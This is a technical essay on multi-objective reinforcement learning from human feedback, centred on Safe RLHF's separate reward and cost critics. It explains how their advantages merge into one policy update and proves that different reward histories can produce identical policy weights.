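# Can a policy's weights show which objective reinforced a behavior?

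## What would it mean for a trained policy to retain the reason a behavior was rewarded?

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scorer rates what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated behavior more likely. Developers use this method to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. They usually want the assistant to be useful and to avoid doing harm, and some training systems use a separate scorer for each aim.

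An assistant asked to clear out a user's old reports might first ask which reports count as old. Two different training histories could explain this question. Users may have rated such questions as helpful because the work that followed fitted their wishes better. Or a scorer for harm may have penalized episodes in which the assistant deleted the wrong files, and asking first became more common as those episodes became rare. The behavior is the same either way, and the trained model may or may not carry a trace of which history it had. A developer who wants the assistant to ask fewer questions without weakening the safety training would like to know which scorer produced them.

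### How a score becomes a change in the weights

The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given state. In a language model, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The policy's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities. A reward model is trained to score responses, here for helpfulness, where higher is better. A cost model is trained to score harm, where lower is better. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) notes in its analysis of policy-gradient methods that the reward in language-model training is typically one number given at the end of the response.

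A single score at the end of a response doesn't show which part earned it. The same score of 0.7 may also be excellent for a hard request and mediocre for an easy one. Many systems therefore add a critic, a network that estimates the future reward to expect from a given state. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the critic differs from the reward model by giving an estimate at every token of an unfinished response and by continuing to learn during training. The reward model stays fixed, but the critic has to track the reward expected under the current policy. A system with a cost model can also train a second critic to estimate expected future cost.

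The advantage measures how much better an action did on one score than the critic predicted for that state. It is defined as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after the policy takes action $a$ there. If expected helpfulness is 0.5 when the request comes in and 0.8 after the assistant opens with a question, the question has an advantage of +0.3. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain the intuition for training on the advantage, which is that a step should make better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average actions less probable.

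The policy-gradient step does exactly that. In words:

change in weights = learning rate × average of (advantage × gradient of log-probability)

and in symbols, over $N$ sampled actions:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(s_i,a_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient of the log-probability has one entry per weight and gives the direction to move the weights to make action $a_i$ more likely in state $s_i$. The advantage is a single number that multiplies this gradient, so the action becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the formula the same way, into a direction and a scalar for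 how good the outcome was.

The direction depends only on the policy, the state and the action. Once the policy has produced an action, helpfulness or harm scores can affect the update on that action only through the size and sign of the multiplier.

### Several critics, one step

With two or more scorers, each action has two or more advantages, but the formula takes only one. Scalarization combines the scores into a single number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a scalarization function as one that projects a vector of values, one per objective, onto a single value, given a set of weights. These are importance weights, not the network's weights. The most common scalarization function is a weighted sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) applies scalarization to language models by merging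 scores for several principles into a single reward signal. For its weighted sum, it takes the starting weights from a logistic regression on human preference data.

Let there be $K$ critics, which give advantages $A_1, \dots, A_K$, and fixed importance weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$. The combined advantage is $\sum_k w_k A_k$, with a negative weight on cost because more cost is worse. Put it into the policy-gradient step, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over sampled actions:

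$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\Big] = \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k$$

The middle step uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each $g_k$ is the gradient that objective $k$ would have produced alone on the same data, so one combined update is the weighted sum of $K$ separate gradients. Computing this sum directly gives the same policy weights as computing and storing all $K$ gradients before adding them up, and it takes less compute.

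If the critics are accurate, it also makes little difference whether training adds up the rewards before passing them to one critic or adds up the advantages from several critics afterward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of components, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the components' expected returns.

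Adding the weighted advantages together loses which objective produced the total. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and cost a weight of −1. In one run, the clarifying question has a helpfulness advantage of +0.8 and a cost advantage of zero, so the combined advantage is 0.8. In another run, the helpfulness advantage is zero, but the question leads to less harm than the cost critic expected, so the cost advantage is −0.8 and the combined advantage is again 0.8. If the two policies had the same parameters beforehand, this action changes them identically. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for whole responses: under equal weights, a response that scores (1, 0) on two rewards is treated the same as one that scores (0, 1).

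Over a batch of actions, the helpfulness gradient and the cost gradient average the same set of directions with different multipliers, so they generally point different ways. But their weighted sum alone does not determine them, because adding any vector to one weighted gradient and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged.

Under the plain formula, the combined step exactly equals the sum of the gradients. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used variant, departs from this slightly. It takes several steps on one batch and stops updating on an action once the action's probability has risen far enough, if its advantage is positive, or fallen far enough, if its advantage is negative. The sign of a combined advantage depends on all $K$ objectives together, so from the second step onward the update need not equal the sum of $K$ updates that each had their own cutoff. If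 anything, this entangles the objectives further, because whether a helpfulness score still affects an action can now depend on the cost score.

All of this assumes shared parameters, meaning weights that every objective's gradient may change. Zhan and Cao (2021), in *Efficient Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning via Multiple-Gradient Descent with Iteratively Discovered Weight-Vector Sets*, use notation that separates parameters common to all objectives from parameters that belong to only one. In a standard language-model policy, every trainable weight is shared.

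### Objective provenance and three tests for it

Separate critics hold separate information during training. MacGlashan's group used this to diagnose agents in simulated control tasks. They gave each component of the reward its own value estimate, then measured a component's influence by how much the direction of policy improvement changed when they left it out. In a task where an agent must land a spacecraft, the crash penalty had high influence early in training and less later on, while the reward for a successful landing had almost none at first. In one of their illustrations, a component gives a large reward but has little influence, because the reward is about the same whatever the agent does. A component's reward therefore reinforces a behavior only if it differs between actions.

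However, MacGlashan and colleagues measure these influences using the critics, and they still use the recombined total to improve the policy. An assistant can run without its critics, so a developer may well release only the policy and either keep the critics or delete them.

Objective provenance is the information about which objective's signal reinforced a given behavior, and by how much. To a first approximation one can write it as a ledger. For a behavior $b$, such as opening with a clarifying question in a given situation, objective $k$'s entry is

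$$P_k(b) = \sum_{t} \alpha\, w_k\; g_{k,t} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(b)$$

Objective $k$'s entry is the change in the log-probability of $b$ caused by $k$'s share of the step alone at each update $t$, summed over training. For small steps, the entries of all the objectives sum to the total change in the log-probability of $b$.

The ledger records what reinforced a behavior, which can differ from what the behavior depended on. Suppose the harm penalty makes questions common early in training, and the helpfulness ratings reinforce them strongly only after they cover enough of them. Helpfulness gets the larger entry, even though there might have been hardly any questions to rate without the penalty.

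Three tests distinguish stronger and weaker senses in which a policy could retain this information. In the most demanding test, an investigator receives only the weights of the finished network, with no account of its training, and has to say whether helpfulness or harm avoidance reinforced the question.

Recovering the reason from the weights plus training records is easier than recovering it from the weights alone. The investigator also has logged scores, per-objective advantages, copies of the policy saved during training, and perhaps the critics. If the logs are complete, the investigator can calculate how much each objective contributed to reinforcing the behavior. The information may then exist in the developer's files even if the model doesn't retain it.

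The remaining test is whether the policy behaves differently when the two objectives favor different actions. In most training episodes, a good clarifying question both pleases the user and prevents damage, so both objectives reward it. In one test case, the user makes an ambiguous request about a disposable copy of the files, so a question would help even though nothing is at risk. In another, a user who has made it plain that questions are unwelcome requests a risky deletion. If the policy asks only in the risky case, that is limited evidence that the harm penalty reinforced asking, because helpfulness raters may have liked questions best when a request involved deletion, which would produce the same pattern.

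The tests are not independent, because a policy's output probabilities depend only on its weights and its input. A short proof shows that two different training histories can end in exactly the same weights. When they do, neither inspecting the network nor running behavioral experiments can distinguish the histories, and the only way to tell them apart is from records.

The claim that a policy loses the reason for a reward means both that every update merges the objectives into a single step and that nobody can later separate the merged result from the weights. The arithmetic above supports the first part for any system that trains one policy on a combined advantage, such as Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm with separate models. It does not settle the second. The two addends of 342 can't be recovered from the sum alone, but if we know that the first was a multiple of 100 and the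 second was smaller than 100, we can work out that they were 300 and 42. Training can have a similar structure. Suppose the cost model responded only to file operations and the helpfulness raters saw only recipes. Every update would still add the two gradients together, but an investigator who knew about the split could easily attribute most behaviors. That knowledge is itself a very short training record, so part of the question is how much outside information an attribution needs.

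### The cause of a behavior and the goal of a policy

"Reason" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The reason the assistant asks might be the training signal that made asking more likely, or it might be something the assistant is trying to achieve. "Reinforced for avoiding cost" describes the training signal. It does not imply that the policy wants to avoid cost or represents cost in any form.

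The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in methods such as PPO, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the agent need not come to value the reward signal itself. For example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines for recognizing trash and putting it away were active when the reward came. The policy-gradient formula fits this picture, because the advantage multiplies the update but is never an input to the network. A harm penalty could therefore strengthen a habit of asking whenever a request is ambiguous, even if the network never estimates harm.

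Critics of the essay can fairly reply that the formula doesn't prevent training from producing a network that pursues reward, for instance by running a learned planning procedure. The formula is compatible with both networks that pursue reward and networks that don't. Similarly, a policy that learned to ask entirely from cost penalties may contain no goal of avoiding harm, and one that learned to ask entirely from helpfulness ratings may contain that goal if the raters rewarded visible caution. An investigator who finds a representation of harm active when the assistant asks its question has therefore learned something about how the policy now works, but not which scorer put the representation there.

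## Where do separate reward and cost critics become one update?

Conventional training from human feedback starts from a single preference label, so there is little to merge later. Safe RLHF keeps helpfulness and harm separate for much longer, which makes it easy to find where they merge. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applies the method to Alpaca-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and gives the equations for each step from human labels to changed weights.

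### Two sets of labels and two scorers

Crowdworkers first marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation or financial crime. They then compared two answers to the same question and ranked them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

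This produced two datasets of the same question-answer pairs with different labels. Dai and colleagues trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained the cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks, because rankings alone only order answers by harmfulness. The safety marks add a zero point, with unsafe answers above it and safe ones below, so a limit on average cost has a definite meaning.

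Both scorers started as copies of the same pretrained model, but the researchers trained them independently. At this stage the labels, datasets and scorers are still separate.

### Two advantages that share a penalty

The policy writes a response, and each scorer gives it a single number. That number counts only at the last token, so the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$ are zero at every earlier token $t$.

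Both streams also receive part of another signal. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers often penalize it for departing from a reference model, here a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the training round. Let $k_t$ be the log of the policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the reference model's probability for it. Averaged over sampled responses, this log ratio measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty has the name KL penalty. Each stream gets half:

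$$\hat r_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k_t \qquad\qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k_t$$

The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1 in all three rounds of training. The half shares make sense once the streams recombine. Later in the calculation, the cost stream gets a weight $\lambda$ relative to the reward stream, and the total is divided by $1+\lambda$:

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,k_t$$

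The penalty for drift therefore stays the same whatever weight cost has at the time.

However, each stream now combines its scorer's output with part of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A token can therefore have a high cost partly because the policy has drifted there. A developer who logged the two streams as "helpfulness" and "harm" would mislabel that part of the signal. An accurate record of what reinforced a behavior needs to list the drift penalty separately.

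The algorithm uses $\hat r_t$ and $\hat c_t$ to estimate a reward advantage $\hat A^r_t$ and a cost advantage $\hat A^c_t$ for every token. A positive cost advantage pushes the update toward making the token less likely.

### Clipping, and the line where the losses merge

Because PPO takes several steps on each batch, the policy soon differs from the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio $\rho_t$, the current probability of the token divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The ratio starts at 1. The two losses are

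$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A^r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^r_t\big)\Big]$$

$$L_C = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A^c_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^c_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Dai and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the range is 0.9 to 1.1. Suppose the policy sampled a token with probability 0.20, and the token's reward advantage is positive. The reward loss falls as the token's probability rises to 0.22, then goes flat, so its gradient is zero. If the reward advantage is negative, the loss goes flat below 0.18 instead. This stops the policy from changing too much in response to a single batch.

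Reward and cost are still separate here, and a developer could compute the gradient of each loss and store both. The next line merges them:

$$L = \frac{L_R - \lambda L_C}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on cost. The division by $1+\lambda$ keeps the overall size of the loss in check when $\lambda$ is large. The policy then takes one step, with learning rate $\alpha$:

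$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_k) - \alpha\gamma \nabla L_{\mathrm{PTX}}(\theta_k)$$

The last term trains the policy on ordinary example text alongside the reinforcement learning and uses neither scorer. Dai and colleagues used Alpaca's instruction data because they had no access to the original pretraining data, and they lowered the term's coefficient $\gamma$ from 8 in the first round to 2 and then 1. The final weights therefore reflect helpfulness, harm, drift and imitation of examples.

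On the first step for each batch, every ratio equals 1 and no token is outside the range. The scorers' part of the step then reduces to the policy-gradient formula with the combined advantage

$$\frac{\hat A^r_t - \lambda \hat A^c_t}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on reward and $-\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on cost.

### Does it matter whether the merger comes before the clip?

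OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, combines reward and cost one step earlier. Its training loop updates a reward critic and a cost critic separately, each with its own optimizer. It then passes both advantages to the policy-update function, which combines them in its first line. The library's Lagrangian version of PPO uses the same formula as above, the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage, all divided by $1+\lambda$. The PPO code then clips once, on the combined advantage. OmniSafe's code is separate from the code released with Safe RLHF, so it isn't evidence of how Dai and colleagues clipped when they trained their own models.

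While the ratio stays within the range, the order makes no difference. Outside the range, whether the order matters depends on the signs of the advantages. For example, a token that is both more helpful and less harmful than expected might have a reward advantage of +0.5 and a cost advantage of −0.5. Both objectives reinforce the token, and with $\lambda = 1$ the combined advantage is +0.5. Once the ratio passes 1.1, a single clip removes the incentive to raise the token's probability further.

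With the two losses as published, clipping stops only the reward share of the update. The cost loss takes the smaller of two negative numbers, which is the unclipped one, so the cost share keeps making the token more likely. The formula clips cost as if more of it were better and reverses the sign only afterward, which leaves updates that lower cost without a limit. Reversing the sign of the cost advantage before clipping would fix this. The error may be in the published notation and not in the training code.

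The table shows this case and two where the objectives conflict, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each result is the multiplier on the gradient of the token's probability ratio. A positive value makes the token more likely, and zero means the token no longer contributes.

| Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Ratio | Merge, then clip once | Clip each loss as published | Reverse cost's sign, then clip each |
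|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.15 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| +0.8 | +0.4 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

In the second row, the token is both helpful and harmful, and helpfulness outweighs harm. With a single clip, the token counts as good overall and its probability has already risen enough, so the update doesn't raise it further. With corrected separate clips, the reward term has reached its clip limit but the cost term hasn't, so the update lowers the token's probability. In the third row, harm outweighs helpfulness, and the update with corrected separate clips raises the token's probability.

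Clipping reward and cost separately keeps them apart slightly longer, since the update is still an exact sum of a reward part and a cost part. But the two parts aren't independent, because the ratio determines whether the cost part still contributes, and earlier reward steps helped move that ratio. In all three versions, only the sum changes the policy's weights.

### The exchange rate changes during training

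The weight on cost is not fixed. Safe RLHF sets a limit on average cost and updates $\lambda$ according to how far the policy is from it:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \eta\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

$J_C$ is the average cost minus the limit. Dai and colleagues estimated it with a moving average of the cost model's outputs. The multiplier $\lambda$ has a separate learning rate, $\eta$, and it rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. With $\lambda$ at 1, $\eta$ at 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ to about 1.08. The researchers set the limit at 0 in the first round and tightened it to −3 in the later two.

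As $\lambda$ changes, the same pair of scores can have opposite effects. Suppose a token has a reward advantage of +0.5 and a cost advantage of +0.4. The combined advantage is +0.05 when $\lambda$ is 1 and −0.1 when $\lambda$ is 2, so training would reinforce the token in the first case and discourage it in the second.

All prompts also share the same multiplier. If the policy starts giving harmful answers to medical questions, the average cost goes up, which raises $\lambda$. Cost then counts for more when the assistant handles a request to delete files, and helpfulness, whose weight is $1/(1+\lambda)$, counts for less. How strongly each objective reinforced a clarifying question can therefore depend on what the policy was doing in unrelated conversations at the time.

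To reconstruct the contributions, an investigator would need the value of $\lambda$ at each step as well as both advantages. OmniSafe's Lagrangian algorithm logs $\lambda$, but the saved model files contain the policy network and, if the developer uses one, a normalizer for its inputs. They omit the critics, and the standard log keeps averages over a training epoch, not the two advantages of each action.

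### How later systems merge the signals

The same design reappears in a 2025 successor for models that take images as well as text. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, again trained separate reward and cost models on separate preference labels, and again combined them in one objective, with $\lambda$ times expected cost subtracted from expected reward. The main change to the optimization is a cap on $\lambda$. They found that the uncapped version could make training collapse in this setting. Their update is

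$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big[\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - b)\big]$$

where $J_C$ is now the average cost itself, $b$ is the limit and the projection moves any value outside the range from 0 to $\nu_{\max}$ back to the nearest end. This is a small change with a practical effect. In Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, $\lambda$ can never reach zero, and when it is very small it recovers slowly. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the same violation that raised it by 8% in the example above raises it by less than 0.1%. Under the newer rule, $\lambda$ can fall to zero and rise again at full speed.

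Ji and colleagues also describe how $\lambda$ changed during a run. The initial model exceeded the cost limit, so $\lambda$ quickly rose to its cap and stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer. It then oscillated as the policy hovered near the limit, and finally fell to zero. When $\lambda$ is zero, cost drops out of the objective, and the scorers' part of the update depends only on helpfulness.

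An investigator with a log of $\lambda$ can use the timing to rule out a cost penalty applied in the last phase as the cause of a behavior that first appeared in that phase. But a habit that the cost penalty established earlier may persist into the last phase and continue to be reinforced for helpfulness, in which case the final weights contain both contributions.

General-purpose training tools make it easiest to combine the reward and cost advantages before computing the policy loss. In verl, an open library for reinforcement learning on language models, the standard interface for a policy loss takes one set of advantages. The PPO loss that Thinking Machines documents for Tinker, its training service, also uses a single advantage for each token and clips the probability ratio to within 0.2 of 1. A developer with two critics must either combine their outputs before calling such a function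 or write a custom loss. Other designs replace the moving multiplier with fixed penalties or projected updates, or replace the critics with rewards normalized within a group of responses.

### What separation before the merger achieved

Separate labels help even before reinforcement learning begins. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time when judging helpfulness and 66.53% when judging safety, but 61.65% when giving a single overall preference. When the researchers checked the work themselves, their approval rate was at least 90% for the separate labels and below 80% for the single label. People apparently find it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately than to weigh one against the other.

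Ordinary PPO on the single-label data made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. That comparison changed the labels, the scorers and the balancing at once, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

A comparison with fixed weights on the cost better isolates the effect of the balancing. The researchers kept both scorers and trained on the reward minus a constant times the cost, using seven constants from 0.01 to 100. At the low values (0.01 and 0.5) and the high ones (5, 10 and 100), training improved one objective at the expense of the other. Constants of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF's. The fixed-weight versions and Safe RLHF both merge reward and cost into one update. They differ in whether the weight on the cost changes during training, and the results are evidence that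 a changing weight works better.

Ji and colleagues found something similar on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model for images and text. With a fixed multiplier, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With a multiplier that changed during training, win rates for both helpfulness and safety were about 70% across a range of starting values. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, however, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. The two are compatible, since Ji's group varied only the starting value and capped the multiplier, but the robustness may not carry over to every setup.

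In Safe RLHF's best-known result, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These 2023 results come from a small model in single-turn conversations. Each round also used new preference data and newly trained scorers, and from the second round the researchers added prompts from their own attempts to provoke harmful answers. The drop therefore reflects the whole procedure, not just the use of separate reward and cost signals.

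Balancing two objectives doesn't give the best score on each. On a benchmark from Ji's group, one image model reached a safety win rate of 0.957 when the group trained it with PPO for safety alone. With Safe RLHF-V, its safety win rate was 0.579, and its helpfulness win rate rose to 0.770.

All of these experiments measure labels or responses. They show that separate judgments give cleaner signals and that a moving multiplier can balance them well, but they don't show whether the trained weights retain a record of which objective reinforced a behavior. Neither group tested this. A test would need policies for which the researchers know which scorer reinforced a particular behavior, and an investigator who has to work it out without being told.

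## When do different reward histories produce the same weights?

Some pairs of training histories end in exactly the same weights, so an investigator who has only the finished policy cannot tell which history produced it. The proof assumes that the two runs have the same combined advantages at every step, but reward and cost can contribute different amounts to those advantages in each run.

### The proof

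Let $\theta_t$ be the policy's weights after $t$ updates, and let $m_t$ be whatever the optimizer carries from one update to the next, such as a running average of past gradients. Let $\xi_t$ be the random draws for the next update, which pick the prompts and turn the policy's probabilities into actual tokens. Let $\bar A_t$ be the list of combined advantages, one per sampled token. An update is then a fixed rule $U$:

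$$(\theta_{t+1},\, m_{t+1}) = U(\theta_t,\, m_t,\, \xi_t,\, \bar A_t)$$

The learning rate, a clip on the combined advantage and any extra training on example text all belong to $U$. The separate reward and cost advantages affect the update only through $\bar A_t$.

Two runs end with the same weights if they share the same starting weights, optimizer and random draws, and have the same combined advantages $\bar A_t$ at every step. The proof is by induction. If their weights and optimizer states agree after $t$ updates, the shared random draws give them the same prompts and sampled responses, and therefore the same gradients of log-probability. Both runs multiply these gradients by the same combined advantages, so they take the same step and still agree after $t+1$ updates.

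Pairs of runs like this are easy to construct. Let $r$ be the reward model's score, $c$ the cost model's score and $\lambda$ a fixed weight on cost. Choose any function $h$ of the prompt and response, then add $\lambda h$ to the reward and $h$ to the cost:

$$(r + \lambda h) - \lambda (c + h) = r - \lambda c$$

With accurate critics, the combined advantages also stay the same, because expected returns add in the same way as scores. In the extreme case, $h = -c$, the cost model outputs zero for everything and the reward model's score already contains the harm penalty, as might happen if helpfulness raters also marked down harmful answers. So for any run that uses a cost model with a fixed coefficient, there is a possible run that produces identical policy weights but in which only the helpfulness scorer reinforced anything.

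A related result covers a single step of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their scores instead of using a critic. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images with separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and writing quality. They prove that if GRPO adds the rewards before comparing responses, any two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum produce the same update, as long as the competing responses stay fixed. If each reward is normalized separately before adding, an equal weighted sum no longer guarantees the same update.

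Two runs that start from the same weights and receive the same combined gradient at every step end with the same weights, even if their rewards came from different objectives. They behave identically on every input, including prompts that neither run trained on, and any measurement of the network gives the same result for both. The optimizer's saved state doesn't distinguish them either, because the optimizer received only the combined gradient.

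On real hardware, two training runs with the same start and the same draws can still produce slightly different weights, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* by recomputing individual training steps of small networks. With a fixed order of operations and the same hardware and software, the difference was exactly zero. With default settings, it was about $10^{-8}$ for a small image classifier on the same processor and about $10^{-7}$ on a different one.

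These errors can build up over a long run until two runs with the same history end in quite different weights, so different weights don't prove that the histories differed. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2019 paper on deleting a person's data from a trained model, notes that two models with different parameters may have been trained on the same dataset, and that two models with the same parameters may have been trained on different datasets.

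### Three histories of a cautious act

A policy with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. It decides whether to take a cautious act, such as asking before deleting files. Its logit, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability, is

$$z = a + b \times \text{risk}, \qquad P(\text{cautious}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both weights start at zero, so the policy acts cautiously half the time. One batch contains an ordinary prompt with risk 0 and a risky prompt with risk 1, and the policy happens to act cautiously on both. The learning rate is 1. $\lambda$ is also 1, so the combined advantage is half the difference between the reward advantage and the cost advantage.

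The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1 - P$, which is 0.5 here. Each prompt therefore adds half its combined advantage to $a$ and adds that amount multiplied by its risk to $b$. The update sums over the two prompts instead of averaging, which keeps the numbers simple.

In History 1, users found caution helpful on both prompts. In History 2, they found it helpful on the ordinary prompt, and on the risky prompt it led to less harm than the cost critic predicted. In History 3, only the reduction in harm on the risky prompt counted. Advantages not listed in the table are zero.

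| History | Ordinary prompt | Risky prompt | Combined advantages | $a$ | $b$ | P(cautious), ordinary | P(cautious), risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward +1 | reward +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2 | reward +1 | cost −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 3 | none | cost −1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Histories 1 and 2 produce the same weights, but the objectives contributed differently to caution. To first order, the update raises the log-probability of caution on the risky prompt by 0.375. In History 1, all of this increase comes from helpfulness. In History 2, 0.25 comes from cost and 0.125 from helpfulness. That 0.125 comes entirely from training on the ordinary prompt, which also changed $a$, the weight that both prompts share.

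The policy from History 1 is also more cautious when the risk is higher, although its training included no cost signal and users valued caution equally on both prompts. This happens because training on the risky prompt changes both weights, while training on the ordinary prompt changes only one. An investigator who tested this policy at several levels of risk could easily conclude that a harm penalty had shaped it.

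### Where the signal fell

History 3 gives different weights because the reinforcement occurred on different inputs. In this small model, an investigator can work out from the weights which inputs those were. Only the risky prompt moves $b$, so $b$ equals the total push from that prompt, and $a - b$ equals the total push from the ordinary one. Each prompt contributed 0.25 in Histories 1 and 2, but the ordinary prompt contributed nothing in History 3.

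The weights still don't identify cost as the source in History 3, because a reward advantage of +1 on the risky prompt alone would have given the same $a = b = 0.25$. To conclude that the signal on risky prompts came from the cost model, the investigator has to know something about the scorers, such as that users never rated answers to risky prompts.

Real scorers often respond to different inputs, though less neatly than in the earlier example of file operations and recipes. The proof shows that some different reward histories produce the same weights, not that typical ones do. It rules out a method that works from the weights alone for every possible history, but a method could still do well on policies trained with one developer's scorers if those scorers reliably reinforce different behaviors on different inputs. Its accuracy would then depend on that pattern continuing.

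The weights can even fail to show which risk levels the reward signal came from, because two weights are too few to distinguish signals at three levels. Suppose the batch had contained a single prompt with risk 0.5 and a reward advantage of +2. The combined advantage would be 1, and the update would again give $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$.

Researchers have studied this second kind of collision in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe "forging", in which a model owner replaces some training examples with others that produce the same gradient, or nearly the same, and leaves every saved checkpoint unchanged. The weights then don't reveal which examples were used. If exact forging works in both directions between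 two datasets, training on either can produce the same set of models. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure followed, not by the weights it produces.

Suliman's group disputes how much of a threat forging is in practice. When they used existing forging methods to replace every example in a batch, the resulting step differed from the original by at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error they had measured, at two common levels of numerical precision. At a coarser precision, the difference was still 100 times the largest rounding error. A verifier with the saved checkpoints would notice differences this large. The group also suspects that finding a valid batch that matches exactly may be computationally infeasible, even for simple linear models.

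This objection doesn't apply to rewards. A forger has to find different examples whose gradients match in every one of a large model's billions of weights. Histories 1 and 2 use the same examples and gradient directions, so only one number per action has to match, and the formula with $h$ gives that number without a search. A verifier who recomputed every step from the checkpoints and the combined advantages would find zero error under either history.

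### What makes the runs diverge

The assumption of equal combined advantages can fail in several ways in a full training system, most clearly when $\lambda$ is adaptive. Histories 1 and 2 end at the same weights because $\lambda = 1$ makes one unit of avoided cost worth one unit of reward. Dai and colleagues started the second round of Safe RLHF with $\lambda$ at 0.5. At that value, a reward advantage of +1 gives a combined advantage of 0.67, but a cost advantage of −1 gives only 0.33. History 1 then ends at $a = 0.67$ and $b = 0.33$, while History 2 ends at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.17$. The cost advantage would have to be −2 for the histories to match again.

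The construction with $h$ fails if $\lambda$ changes while the scorers stay fixed, because the reward model would have to include an extra $\lambda h$ and $\lambda$ no longer has a single value. Moving part of the score from cost to reward can also change the average cost, which changes $\lambda$. This limits the proof because Safe RLHF adjusts $\lambda$ throughout training, and such a run may have far fewer alternative reward histories that produce exactly the same weights than a run with a fixed $\lambda$.

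Imperfect critics can also make the two runs' weights diverge. Suppose that in History 2 the true expected cost on the risky prompt is 1 and caution reduces it to 0, for an advantage of −1. If the cost critic has just started learning and predicts 0.4, the estimated advantage is −0.4. The combined advantage on that prompt falls to 0.2, and the update gives $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.1$. A reward critic that had already learned its task would not make this error in History 1. The two runs would produce the same weights only if their critics' errors matched after weighting.

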